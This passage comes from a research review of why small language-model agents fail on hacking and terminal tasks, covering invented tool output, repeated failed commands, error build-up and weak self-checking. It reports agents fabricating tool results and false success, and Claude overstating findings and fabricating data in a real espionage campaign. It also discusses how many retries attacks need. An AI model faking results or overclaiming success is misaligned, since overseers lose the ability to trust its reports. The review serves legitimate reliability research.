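Gurram's runs ended when the model gave its answer, so they don't show an invented reply misleading later steps. Another of his experiments comes closer to showing this. After the model had written its first tool request, the harness changed one detail, such as replacing London with Manchester, and returned the result for the altered request. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

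Across 1,085 pairs, the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% with the alteration. The effect was larger in the 376 pairs where the altered run called at least one tool and produced no error messages. Models solved 277 of those tasks without the alteration, but got 186 of those 277 wrong with it. Only 18 pairs went from wrong to right.

The tool in this experiment returned a real result for the wrong city. The model had a fair chance of detecting the error, but it rarely repeated the request correctly. A model would presumably accept a reply it had written itself at least as readily, since that reply would match the expected result.

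Invented results can also deceive the people scoring a test. On 306 unaltered tasks, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when a simple program looked for expected words in its answers, but 5.6% when Gurram checked which tools it had called and whether its answers agreed with their output. In about half of these runs, it had made up a result. Faking success is much harder in hacking tests that require a hidden string or a random secret.

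### Ignoring a reply that is there

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) examined a different error, in which the model has the real output but acts as if it were different. They froze runs of office, web and programming tasks at a decisive moment and asked each model for its next action. They excluded failures caused by a lack of domain knowledge and kept only moments when the history contained enough evidence for a correct decision.

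Qwen2.5 7B acted against the evidence in 41.6% of cases, compared with 32.4% for Qwen2.5 32B and 33.4% for Qwen2.5 72B. The model family mattered too, since Llama 3.1 70B did so in 44.2% of cases, more often than the smallest Qwen model.

The cases most relevant to false reports of success are those in which an action did not have its expected effect, because a model that overlooks this is likely to carry on as though the action had worked. In these cases, the rate fell steadily as model size increased in the Qwen2.5 series, from 55.1% to 46.2% to 37.2%, and was 20.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These figures are approximate because the language model that judged the actions agreed with human labels in only about 76% of a sample of 160.

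Larger models were somewhat better at noticing failure, but none did so reliably. Small models may therefore spend longer following up a success that did not happen, although the tasks did not involve hacking.

### Strings that look like flags

In penetration testing, misread output often takes the form of a false flag. In *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) ran 13 open-source harnesses, mostly with DeepSeek-V3.2, and had more than 15 researchers read over 1,500 logs. Their table lists 28 false flags in six harnesses, but their introduction gives the number of affected harnesses as eight.

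Most of the false flags were real strings that the agent had mistaken for flags. One web page contained a string that decoded to "I'm a Script Kiddie" in curly brackets. Several agents decoded it, assumed it was the flag because it looked like one, and ended the run without exploiting the actual weakness.

On another target, an agent correctly combined two weaknesses, then planted a made-up flag to test whether the attack worked. The page displayed the made-up flag, which showed that the attack worked, but the agent mistook it for the real one. The agent had the security knowledge for the hard part and failed because it lost track of where the text had come from.

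The harness caused other false flags. In one run, the model wrote a placeholder in flag format. A pattern-matching rule in the harness accepted it as the answer and ended the run, although the model had not treated it as the flag. A count of final submissions would have recorded this as a hallucination by the model.

Stronger models also produced false flags. On the challenge with the encoded string, Claude Opus 4.6 did so in one harness and GPT-5.2 did so in another.

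### A frontier model overstates its findings

The best-known example of unsupported claims comes from a real attack described in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic attributes the operation, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's model Claude for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a handful of the intrusions succeeded.

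According to Anthropic, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. It claimed to have obtained login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, which Anthropic described in November 2025 as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic does not say how often its model invented data, so the case cannot show whether frontier models do this less often than small ones. Only Anthropic had access to the evidence, and The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reports objections from critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who called such studies "dubious". Still, the claims about invented data match what Peng and colleagues saw in tests, and they are enough to show that frontier models make this error too.

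Claude's false claims did not prevent the successful intrusions. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025) argues that a small amount of hallucination can help, because it resembles a human tester trying out hypotheses. If a model imagines that a password will work and tries it, the system's reply shows whether it does, and the test takes only one round. This argument applies only if the model makes the attempt and accepts the reply. It does not cover a model that invents the reply, or one that reports success and stops, as Qwen2.5-Coder 14B did after exploiting only some of the services on Erdem's server.

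### Correct answers without visible evidence

A claim can also be true even if it doesn't appear in the tool output, which makes invention harder to detect automatically. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced how six large models obtained 1,056 flags. The record showed a real exploit behind only 62–87% of them, depending on the benchmark. In some of the others, the agent found an exposed flag without attacking anything.

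In 127 cases the flag first appeared in the model's own reasoning, as an invented flag would. Human reviewers concluded that the model had deduced 115 of these flags from the material it had and recalled nine from training. Of the other three, one was a guess, one had leaked from the run's own instructions or files, and one was a case the reviewers could not resolve. A program that treated every string missing from the tool output as invented would have rejected over a hundred legitimate deductions.

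Simpler checks performed no better. Milner and colleagues used a program to classify flags by keywords in the command that produced them, and it marked 28.2% of the flags with a demonstrated exploit behind them and 29.0% of those without. They had to reconstruct the order of actions and replies in the whole run to tell the two groups apart.

### Neither explanation fits invented output well

The more direct causes of invented tool output are the model's tendency to continue the text and a harness that lets it. A lack of security knowledge cannot explain why a model invents weather data. Weak long-horizon coherence is not a good explanation either, since Gurram's models invented results before they had received any tool output, when there was little to keep track of.

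Context loss leads to some fabrication. *AttackPilot* reports that its agent made up performance figures when the real evaluation results were missing from its context, and that explicitly recording those results reduced the problem. Models can differ in how they respond to missing information. GPT-6 Luna guessed at the deleted facts in Lencevicius's study, while Claude Haiku 5.5 declined to guess.

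Both causes can also appear in a single error. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, an agent had to message two users, Mike and Mark, about their passwords. It tried to open Mark's chat with an invalid click, which the researchers attribute to limited knowledge of web interfaces. The screen still showed Mike's chat, but the agent assumed that the switch had worked and sent Mark's password to Mike. Checking the screen would have prevented the leak, even after the invalid click.

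Security knowledge may matter more for catching an invented reply than for producing one. Someone who knows how a login service normally responds would be suspicious of a reply announcing administrator rights, while a model with little security knowledge has less to compare it with. This is an inference, compatible with the finding that Qwen2.5 72B made fewer errors than the 7B version, but the larger model differs in much more than knowledge, and the tasks were not about security.

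Researchers could use Normann and colleagues' Qwen3 4B to test directly whether knowledge helps a model catch false replies. They could insert the same kind of false reply into frozen runs before and after its training, both on weaknesses it had practised and on the container machine. If the trained model questioned false replies only where it had practised, that would be good evidence that knowledge helps. If it questioned them equally often on the container machine, the training would more likely have taught a general habit of checking.

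## Why small models repeat failed commands and make more errors as tasks lengthen

A model can also make mistakes when everything in its history is true. After a failed command, the harness normally adds the command and the error message to the history, assuming the model will read the error and try something else. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested that assumption on six very small models and found that recording the failure made them more likely to repeat the command. Sinha and colleagues studied how errors build up over a long task in models that had all the knowledge they needed. Neither experiment involved hacking, so missing security knowledge cannot have caused the errors.

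### What a recorded failure does to the next command

Gumaan's models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, so even the largest was less than half the size of the Qwen3 4B that Normann and colleagues trained to hack. Most of the tests used a simulated office with 12 tools for jobs such as looking up a contact or writing a file. Gumaan damaged correct tool calls in fixed ways, such as misspelling the tool's name or leaving out a required detail, so all the models faced the same kinds of mistake regardless of which ones they would have made themselves.

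A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so Gumaan could calculate how likely a model was to write the failed call without having it write anything. Corrective gain compares that probability before and after the harness records the failure:

G = ln P(failed call, before the record) − ln P(failed call, after the record)

The gain is positive if the record makes a repeat less likely and negative if it makes one more likely. For example, if the record raised the probability of a repeat from 2% to 10%, the gain would be ln 0.02 − ln 0.10, or about −1.61.

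The gain was negative for all six models, and for at least 90% of the cases in each. It averaged −17.4, which means the failed call became tens of millions of times more likely. The probability of writing any particular call word for word is tiny to begin with, so this increase is less dramatic than it sounds. Per token, the probability rose by a factor of about 2.8.

Gumaan also compared the failed call with the correct call and two other wrong calls. The table shows the failed call's share of the total probability of these four calls. The last column shows how often the model would have repeated the failed call exactly if it always chose the most likely next token. Before the record, that figure was zero for every model.

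| Model | Share before the record | Share after the record | Exact repeats after the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

The average of 19% comes almost entirely from the three SmolLM2 models. The other three rarely or never repeated the failed call exactly, although its share among the four candidates rose sharply in all of them. One reason is that a model can write something that isn't among the four candidates. Another is that Gumaan chose the failed calls, so the models were unlikely to write them in the first place. When a model has chosen a command itself, that command was already likely, so a much smaller increase in its probability could make the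 model choose it again.

### Copying outweighs the error message

After a failure, the history contains the wording of the failed call, which the model can copy, and an error message showing that the call did not work. To separate the effects of the two, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply that acknowledged the call without indicating whether it had worked.

- Copying term = ln P(after the neutral reply) − ln P(before the record)
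- Meaning term = ln P(after the error message) − ln P(after the neutral reply)

The two terms add up to −G. In the example above, suppose the neutral reply alone raised the probability from 2% to 8%, and the error message took it to 10%. The copying term would be 1.39 and the meaning term 0.22, which add up to 1.61.

In the office tasks, the copying term averaged 14.5, or 83% of the total. The meaning term averaged about +2.8, but it would have been negative if the models had learned from the error message. Gumaan suggests that the message made repetition more likely because it named the tool and the faulty detail again.

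In a separate set of tasks, three of the models repaired short Python programs and received real error messages from the Python interpreter. The messages did make a repeat slightly less likely, so the models could make some use of them. But the copying term was typically about 60 times as large as this effect.

In the office tasks, the correct call also became more likely, as it would if copying favored every similar call, but its log probability rose by only 4.3 on average, compared with 17.4 for the failed call. In two of the models, most of the effect on the original call disappeared when Gumaan also recorded the failure of a different wrong call.

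In further tests on the same two models, neither a longer error message that named the correct argument nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls made a measurable difference. A second failure of the same call made a third attempt even more likely. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure helped in all six models and removed 76% of the effect.

### Why deleting the failed attempt does not help

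If the wording of the failed call causes the repetition, deleting the whole attempt might prevent it. Gumaan tested this by letting Qwen2.5 0.5B make its own mistakes on 24 office tasks, with up to six rounds per task.

| What the harness does after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeat an earlier one exactly | Runs ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the call and the error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
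| Keeps both, with an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaces the call with a short description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deletes the failed attempt | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Keeps both, but blocks the model from writing the call again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Replaces the call and blocks it | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deleting the failed call from the history more than doubled the repeats because it returned the model to the same history that had produced the call. The model always wrote the most likely text, so the same history led to the same call. A model that samples its text with some randomness would sometimes make a different call. A harness therefore has to change the history after a failure without leaving the failed call in it.

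Blocking failed calls cut exact repeats from 31% to 8%, but the model solved the same share of tasks as before. When instructed not to repeat calls, the model solved four more of the 24 tasks, although the instruction had no clear effect on repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why. Many of the model's failures did not involve repetition. In 18% of its actions, it wrote prose instead of a tool call, for example announcing that it had cancelled a meeting without cancelling it.

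In one run with blocking, the model kept the same faulty call and added fragments of the error message to it. The block stopped the model from writing one exact string but did not help it find a better call. These variants count as new calls in the table, although a person reading the transcript would probably call them repeats.

The same limit would apply in hacking. A rise in probability from 0.06 to 0.54 multiplies the odds of a repeat by about 18. Suppose a recorded failure had roughly the same effect in a hacking run. If a model had a good alternative, and its chance of choosing the failed command was only 1 in 1,000 before this effect, it would repeat the command less than 2% of the time. If it had few alternatives and that chance was 1 in 4, it would repeat the command 86% of the time. Copying would therefore cause loops mainly in models that lacked the knowledge to do something else.

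### Does the effect disappear in larger models?

In the SmolLM2 series, the average corrective gain became less negative as the models grew, going from −23.9 at 135 million parameters to −18.6 at 360 million and −13.9 at 1.7 billion. The larger models copied less but did not make better use of the error message. Gumaan writes that the effect shrinks with size in every family tested, but SmolLM2 was the only family in the study with more than one size. Across families, the effect does not consistently shrink with size, as it was stronger in Qwen3 0.6B than in the slightly smaller Qwen2.5 0.5B.

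A line fitted through all six models reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to anywhere between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan is right not to use it as a forecast. The models in the hacking experiments, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, are outside the measured range. They did repeat failed commands, but Llama 3.1 8B solved more machines when the harness kept every past command and only the latest output. If copying were the main cause of its failures, keeping every command should have done more harm. Either the effect is weaker at that size, or the benefit of removing old output outweighed the harm of keeping the commands.

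More capable models do respond to what an error message means, as Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) found in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They paused agents just after a database change in a set of simulated everyday apps, then independently varied whether the change had really taken effect and whether the history reported success or failure. The table shows how often GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 went on to complete the task.

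| | History reports success | History reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| The change took effect | 49% | 38% |
| The change did not take effect | 28% | 45% |

In both situations, an accurate message led to better results than a false one. In five of the six other models the researchers tested, the benefit of a success message again depended on whether the change had taken effect, though the evidence was weaker for one of the five.

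GPT-4o mini was the exception, issuing the request again in more than half of its runs in every condition, even when the history correctly reported success. This resembles Gumaan's finding that messages barely changed his models' behavior, but GPT-4o mini is a single model of undisclosed size. Pakhomov and colleagues measured completed tasks, not the probability of writing a particular call, so they did not test whether corrective gain becomes positive in larger models.

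Agents can copy more than failed commands. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that imitate their own earlier replies, more strongly when the context is longer. The researchers reduced this tendency by training models to prefer the kind of reply they give with a shorter context.

### How small errors limit the length of a task

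Repetition wastes rounds, but a model can also fail a long task through many different small mistakes. Suppose it gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and can never repair an error. The probability of completing H steps is then pᴴ. To find the length at which it succeeds with probability s, set pᴴ = s and take logarithms of both sides, which gives H ln p = ln s, and therefore:

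H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with a step accuracy of 0.9 has about a 50% chance of completing a 7-step task. With an accuracy of 0.99, it has the same chance on a task of about 69 steps, and with 0.999, about 693 steps. When step accuracy is close to 1, this length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors can complete tasks about ten times as long. Model A in the 20-step attack had a step accuracy of 0.97, which corresponds to about 23 steps and explains why it finished slightly more than half of its runs.

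Sinha and colleagues conclude that short tests can hide large differences between models. A small model with 99% accuracy per step and a frontier model with 99.9% would score almost the same on a two-step puzzle. In a 200-step attack, the small model would succeed 13% of the time and the frontier model 82%. By the same arithmetic, a modest improvement in a small model's step accuracy could let it complete much longer attacks.

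The formula leaves out recovery, which is often possible in hacking. If a model with a step accuracy of 0.9 gets one more try after each failure, with the same chance of success, its effective accuracy rises to 0.99 and the length it can manage rises from 7 steps to 69. But if it repeats the failed command in half of those second tries, its effective accuracy is only 0.945 and the length is about 12 steps. Under these assumptions, repetition would remove most of the benefit of a second try.

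### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues ran their running-total experiment on Qwen3 models of 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models of 4, 12 and 27 billion. Each turn, the model looked up a word's number and added it to a running total, answering without reasoning first. Larger models kept the total correct for more turns, and the gains showed no sign of tapering off. Even the best model, Qwen3 32B, fell to a 50% success rate in under 15 turns, which corresponds to a constant accuracy of less than 95.5% per step.

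The task supplied all the necessary knowledge, so the larger models' advantage must have come from something else. The models were nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two of them. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and much faster when they also had to look up each number. The difficulty therefore seems to be updating a result while also doing something else, which is close to what long-horizon coherence means.

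Qwen3 8B's score needs some caution because some of its errors were in following the format rather than keeping the total. The model often showed its working inside the answer, which the instructions forbade, and the researchers counted those answers as wrong.

### How earlier errors lead to later ones

Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. This could happen because the history was getting longer or because it was filling up with mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a mix of right and wrong answers, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

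Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. Accuracy fell less in larger models, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. But as the share of wrong answers in the history increased, accuracy fell even in these models. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning, and in their tests, using a larger model did not prevent it.

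Their explanation is that a language model learns to write the most likely continuation, and a text full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. This is related to the copying that Gumaan measured. But each turn called for a new total, so the models can't have been copying a particular string and seem instead to have picked up a pattern of giving wrong answers.

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3 models on a related task with 400 easy steps, again without reasoning. For each record, the model had to write how many it had processed so far and either do a small sum or report that the record was a repeat. Qwen3 8B never lost count in 8,000 steps, so errors do not always increase as a task gets longer.

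However, the count was easy to disturb. When Serval changed one count in the history to a number ten too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. It may have been following its instructions, which told it to carry the previous count forward. When a reminder of the correct count preceded each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs. Irrelevant text before each record also made the count fail in all 20 runs. A hacking history usually contains a lot of irrelevant text, because most command output turns out to be useless.

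Recognising a record seen earlier is closer to remembering whether one has already tried a command. Qwen3 8B's chance of making its first recognition error rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second. It missed some records it had seen 150 or more steps earlier and mistook some new ones for old. In a hacking run, such errors could make a model repeat a failed command or skip one it had never tried. From step 173 onwards, the error rate fell with model size, from 1.3% per step at 8 billion parameters to 0.16% at 14 billion and 0.05% at 32 billion.

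### Reasoning before acting

In the running-total task, reasoning before answering removed the effect of earlier errors. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning did not refer to their earlier answers. They also suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, makes a model less likely to continue the pattern of the preceding text.

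Gemma 3 models asked to think step by step still made more errors after a history of mistakes, even when that history included written-out reasoning. Telling them to check the previous total before continuing helped in the early turns, but the checks filled the context window sooner. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on gained almost nothing from the instruction and sometimes made new mistakes while checking.

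Reasoning also let models do more in one reply. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on V3, managed over 100 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. Newer frontier models can still struggle with long tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026), a test of 3D modelling, reports that scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra fall as the number of stages grows.

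The Qwen3 result is relevant to small hacking agents because it came from training rather than size, and developers already train small models to reason. But a hacking agent can't ignore its earlier work as safely as those models could. In the running-total task, every word and number was still in the history, so a model could recalculate the total from the beginning. A hacking agent that disregards its earlier conclusions may have to repeat a long search.

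Keeping only the most recent turns has a similar drawback, since it could delete a password found in round 5 of an attack. The method helped Gemma 3 12B keep the total correct for longer because the latest total already contained everything the model needed from earlier turns.

### From simulated tasks to a real shell

The experiments show that repeated commands and growing error rates can occur without any lack of security knowledge, but they don't show how many failed hacking attempts have these causes. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar patterns in other researchers' notes on failed agent runs, and estimated that they appeared in about 20% of failures in general assistant tasks, 33% in online shopping and 48% in simulated household tasks. These figures have the same weakness as the counts from hacking transcripts, since the notes cannot show that earlier errors caused later ones.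 In a hacking run, a difficult target could cause both the early and the late errors, even if the early errors in the history had no effect on the later ones.

A real shell also differs from a running total because a failed command can change the system, for example by locking an account or stopping a service. Deleting the attempt from the history does not undo the damage. Pakhomov and colleagues tested a comparable situation in 319 paused runs of a planning task in which an agent had saved a wrong value. When the harness added a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 got 66% of the next few values right, compared with 51% after a note with no useful content. When the harness instead rewrote the history as if the agent had saved the correct value, although the wrong one was still stored, they got 44% right, compared with 50% with an unedited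 history. Most of that drop came from values other than the one the harness had rewritten, and the researchers could not explain why.

A harness for a small model could replace a failed command with a short, accurate note of what went wrong and what had changed. This would remove the wording Gumaan's models copied while keeping the information the larger models needed. The model would still have to work out what to try next, and Gumaan's 0.5-billion-parameter model did not solve more tasks when descriptions replaced its failed calls.

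## The same errors in general terminal tasks

Gumaan's simulated office and Sinha and colleagues' running totals are very different from work in a real shell. Suvarna and colleagues gave two small models and GLM-5.2 real command-line tasks, most of them unrelated to security. If the small models make the same errors on these tasks as in hacking runs, those errors don't depend on a lack of security knowledge. They could still come from a lack of other knowledge, since a model has to understand the software it is repairing.

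The small models were Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on terminal tasks. Both attempted the 100 tasks in OpenThoughts-TBLite and the 89 harder tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. OpenThoughts' published task list for the easier set is mostly software and data work, such as fixing a broken program or merging files. Judging by their names, about eight of these tasks concern security. Most of those involve investigating a break-in, and only one calls for an exploit.

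*Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) lists the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Version 2.1 kept these tasks and repaired 28 of them. About a dozen of the 89 concern security, and roughly half of those involve an attack, such as breaking a cipher. Security therefore makes up about a tenth of the two sets together. Suvarna and colleagues give no separate score for it.

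### Labels for the failed runs

GPT-5 checked a sample of failed runs for nine kinds of failure, and a run could match more than one. The table shows results for five of the nine, on the easier set under the main harness.

| Failure | What the model does | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Step repetition | Repeats a step although nothing material has changed | Among the most frequent in all three models, and more frequent in the small ones |
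| Weak checking | Checks its work but misses what matters, or fabricates evidence of success | Same |
| Disobeying the specification | Contradicts an explicit requirement of the task | Same |
| Not knowing when to stop | Continues after success, or after the attempt has become futile | Similar in small and large models |
| Looping after context overflow | Hits the context limit, then proposes a failed approach as if it were new | At most 2.8% of failed runs |

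Small models also repeat steps in tasks where security knowledge hardly matters, and this is the error closest to the repeated failed commands in hacking transcripts. Most of the repetition happened when the context window was not full, which fits Gumaan's finding that a model can copy a failed command that is still in its context. The 2.8% may not hold on consumer hardware, though. In their harness comparison, Suvarna and colleagues gave the models a window of 256,000 tokens, about 32 times the cap that Probst and colleagues set for their local models.

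The comparison between small and large models is inexact. GLM-5.2 solved more tasks, so its failures were probably on harder ones. The researchers also report no check of GPT-5's labels against human labels. Large models can also check their own work poorly. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports overclaiming in 78.1% of 800 research runs by eight models, including GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8.

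### Short tasks that take many rounds

Few terminal tasks need the many rounds that agents often take to do them. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) told agents how many rounds they had, stopped them at that limit, and recorded the lowest limit under which either of two models passed. That lowest limit measures how many times a model has to read output before it can choose its next commands.

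In a sample from Terminal-Bench 2.0, 89% of the 37 solved tasks needed no more than three rounds. The median task needed only one, so a model could write all the commands at once without reading any output. With no limit on rounds, the median was eight. Much of the history that a model has to keep track of on these tasks therefore comes from rounds it didn't need.

Huang and colleagues did not audit the easier set, but their result still limits what Suvarna and colleagues' study can show about long-horizon coherence. In an attack, the attacker often gets the information needed for one step only after the previous step has worked. A model could do well on these tasks and still fail to stay coherent through such an attack.

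### One attempt and thirty-two

Suvarna and colleagues had each model attempt every task 32 times to distinguish tasks it could not do from tasks it did unreliably. Every attempt started in a fresh copy of the environment, and a program checked the result. The table gives the results for the easier set.

| Model | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 32 | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|
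| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 85.0% | 15.0% |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 84.0% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 92.0% | 8.0% |

With extra attempts, the gap between GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B falls from 17.7 points to 8.0. Some of this narrowing was inevitable because GLM-5.2 had less room to improve. The extra attempts removed 74% of Qwen3.5-9B's shortfall, 64% of Tmax-9B's and 71% of GLM-5.2's. So on the easier set, all three models failed mostly on tasks they could sometimes solve, as Model A did in the 20-step attack.

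Frontier models are unreliable in security work too. In *CWE-bench* (2026), a set of defensive security tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.1% with one attempt and 79.2% with four.

On the harder set, allowing 32 attempts raised Qwen3.5-9B from 21.6% to 56.2% and Tmax-9B from 31.5% to 61.8%, which closed only 44% of each model's gap to 100%. Qwen3.5-9B never solved 39 of the 89 tasks, and Tmax-9B never solved 34. On those tasks, the small models look more like Model B, which lacked something it needed.

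None of those tasks is impossible, since Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that every task in version 2.1 has been solved. But a model that solves a task 5% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of failing all 32 attempts. Time limits can also cause failures. *Benchmarks as Software* reports that changing the harness lowered the same OpenAI model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget for each task closed the gap. Even when a model does lack an ability that a task requires, what it lacks may not be knowledge.

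Comparing the two small models shows what further training can change. On the easier set, Tmax-9B's solve rate in a single attempt was 13 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, but it solved one task fewer when given 32 attempts. Its training seems to have made it more reliable at tasks that Qwen3.5-9B could already solve occasionally. On the harder set, the number of tasks solved at least once was five higher for Tmax-9B, so the training may also have added some new ability.

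Small models have improved quickly at this kind of work. Under another harness, terminus-2, Qwen3.5-9B averaged 40.1% on the easier set. Huang and colleagues ran the older Qwen3 8B under the same harness, and it solved 3.4% without reasoning and less than 9.1% with reasoning. The settings may have differed in other ways, but a gap this large suggests much of the improvement came with the newer model. Training Qwen3 8B on records of long terminal tasks raised its score without reasoning to 9.1%.

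The gap to the frontier is larger than the comparison with GLM-5.2 suggests. GLM-5.2 solved 62.3% of the harder set in one attempt, while the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists GPT-6 Astra at 87.4% in a different harness. Suvarna and colleagues also report two scores for GLM-5.2 on the easier set with the same harness, 72.8% in the main results and 79.7% in a three-trial comparison, without explaining the difference. The higher score would widen the single-attempt gap between GLM-5.2 and Tmax-9B to about 25 points.

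### Choosing the run that worked

Repeated attempts are of little use unless someone can tell which ones succeeded, so Suvarna and colleagues had every model choose one of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 runs on each task. Each model read the task, the commands and the output, but not the private reasoning. It wrote a short analysis of each run and gave it a score between 0 and 1, and the highest-scoring run became its choice.

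On the easier set, a random choice succeeds 42.0% of the time and a perfect one 85.0%, so the possible gain is 43 points. GLM-5.2's choices succeeded 64.6% of the time, which recovers 53% of that gain:

(64.6 − 42.0) / (85.0 − 42.0) = 0.53

Tmax-9B recovered 31% and Qwen3.5-9B recovered 28%. On one task, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in only one of its 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes, so its choice was no better than a random one. GLM-5.2 picked out the single successful run every time.

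GLM-5.2 also chose better on the harder set, recovering 65% of the possible gain compared with 41% and 45% for the small models. Its lead on this set was smaller when the models judged runs from Tmax-9B or GLM-5.2 itself. On those runs, GLM-5.2 recovered 52%, and the small models recovered between 41% and 47%.

Neither explanation directly accounts for this weakness. The run is already over, so the model has no plan to maintain, but it must still connect distant pieces of text in a log of up to 48,000 tokens (128,000 on the harder set). A model may also choose badly because it can't recognize a correct result or overlooks a requirement.

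Weak checking can look like a loss of coherence in a transcript. When Qwen2.5-Coder 14B declared Erdem's server finished while services were still untouched, the model may have kept track of its goal but misjudged whether it had reached it. Suvarna and colleagues tested only judgements made from text, and suggest letting the model run its own tests on the finished work. A small model might judge its work better that way if it can identify what to test.

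### Predicting success before starting

The researchers also asked each model, before it acted, how likely it was to solve the task. They averaged five answers per task and subtracted the actual success rate. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder set, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points.

Adding these figures to the success rates shows that the models' predictions hardly differed. On the easier set, GLM-5.2's predicted success rate was about 86%, Tmax-9B's about 77% and Qwen3.5-9B's about 80%. The small models were more overconfident mainly because they succeeded less often. On one task that GLM-5.2 usually solved and Qwen3.5-9B never did, both models predicted an 88% chance of success.

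Brier scores show a similar pattern. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better, and a model that always answered 50% would score 0.25. On the easier set, GLM-5.2 scored 0.21 and the small models scored between 0.30 and 0.40, which is worse than if they had always answered 50%.

Poor predictions made before the first command suggest that small models are poor at judging the limits of their own abilities. They aren't evidence of weak long-horizon coherence, because the model has no earlier steps to lose track of. In hacking, a model that predicts success for nearly every line of attack could have little basis for choosing between them or abandoning a poor one, though this study didn't test that.

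### What changes when the task is an attack

An attacker can often tell which run succeeded without a judge. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding a hidden string or gaining unauthorised access usually makes success obvious. If Qwen3.5-9B's results on the easier set carried over to such a task, an attacker making 32 attempts would succeed 85% of the time, compared with 54% if the model had to choose one of the runs itself. Small models' weakness at checking finished work therefore holds them back less in hacking than in software work.

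Wei and colleagues tested repeated attempts with Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on three sets of capture-the-flag challenges. Success rose as they increased the number of attempts to ten and the limit on rounds to 30, but each increase helped less than the one before.

Many steps toward the hidden string offer no such confirmation. A scan may have missed a machine, or a password that fails on one service may work on another. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner et al., 2026) scored agents on checkpoints within realistic challenges. The best model completed 35% of the checkpoints on average and did worst where it had to make unusual discoveries or adapt over a longer run. An attacker's model has no list of checkpoints to compare its progress with.

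Those missing confirmations can greatly increase the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose an attack has four stages and a model succeeds at each 42% of the time, independently of the others. If it can tell when a stage has failed and retry only that stage, it needs about 10 stage attempts on average. If it can check only the final result and goes through all four stages each time, it needs about 32 full runs, or nearly 130 stage attempts. Poor checking during a run could therefore limit a small model even when the final result is easy to confirm.

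Repeated attempts also require a target that the attacker can reset or copy. Suvarna and colleagues started every attempt in a fresh environment, and Wei and colleagues give the example of analysing a program on the attacker's own computer. A live network may block the attacker's address after a failed attempt, which makes the next one harder. The small models' scores at 32 attempts are therefore a better guide to what they could do with a copied program than against a defended network.

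## Short web attacks compared with chains across several machines

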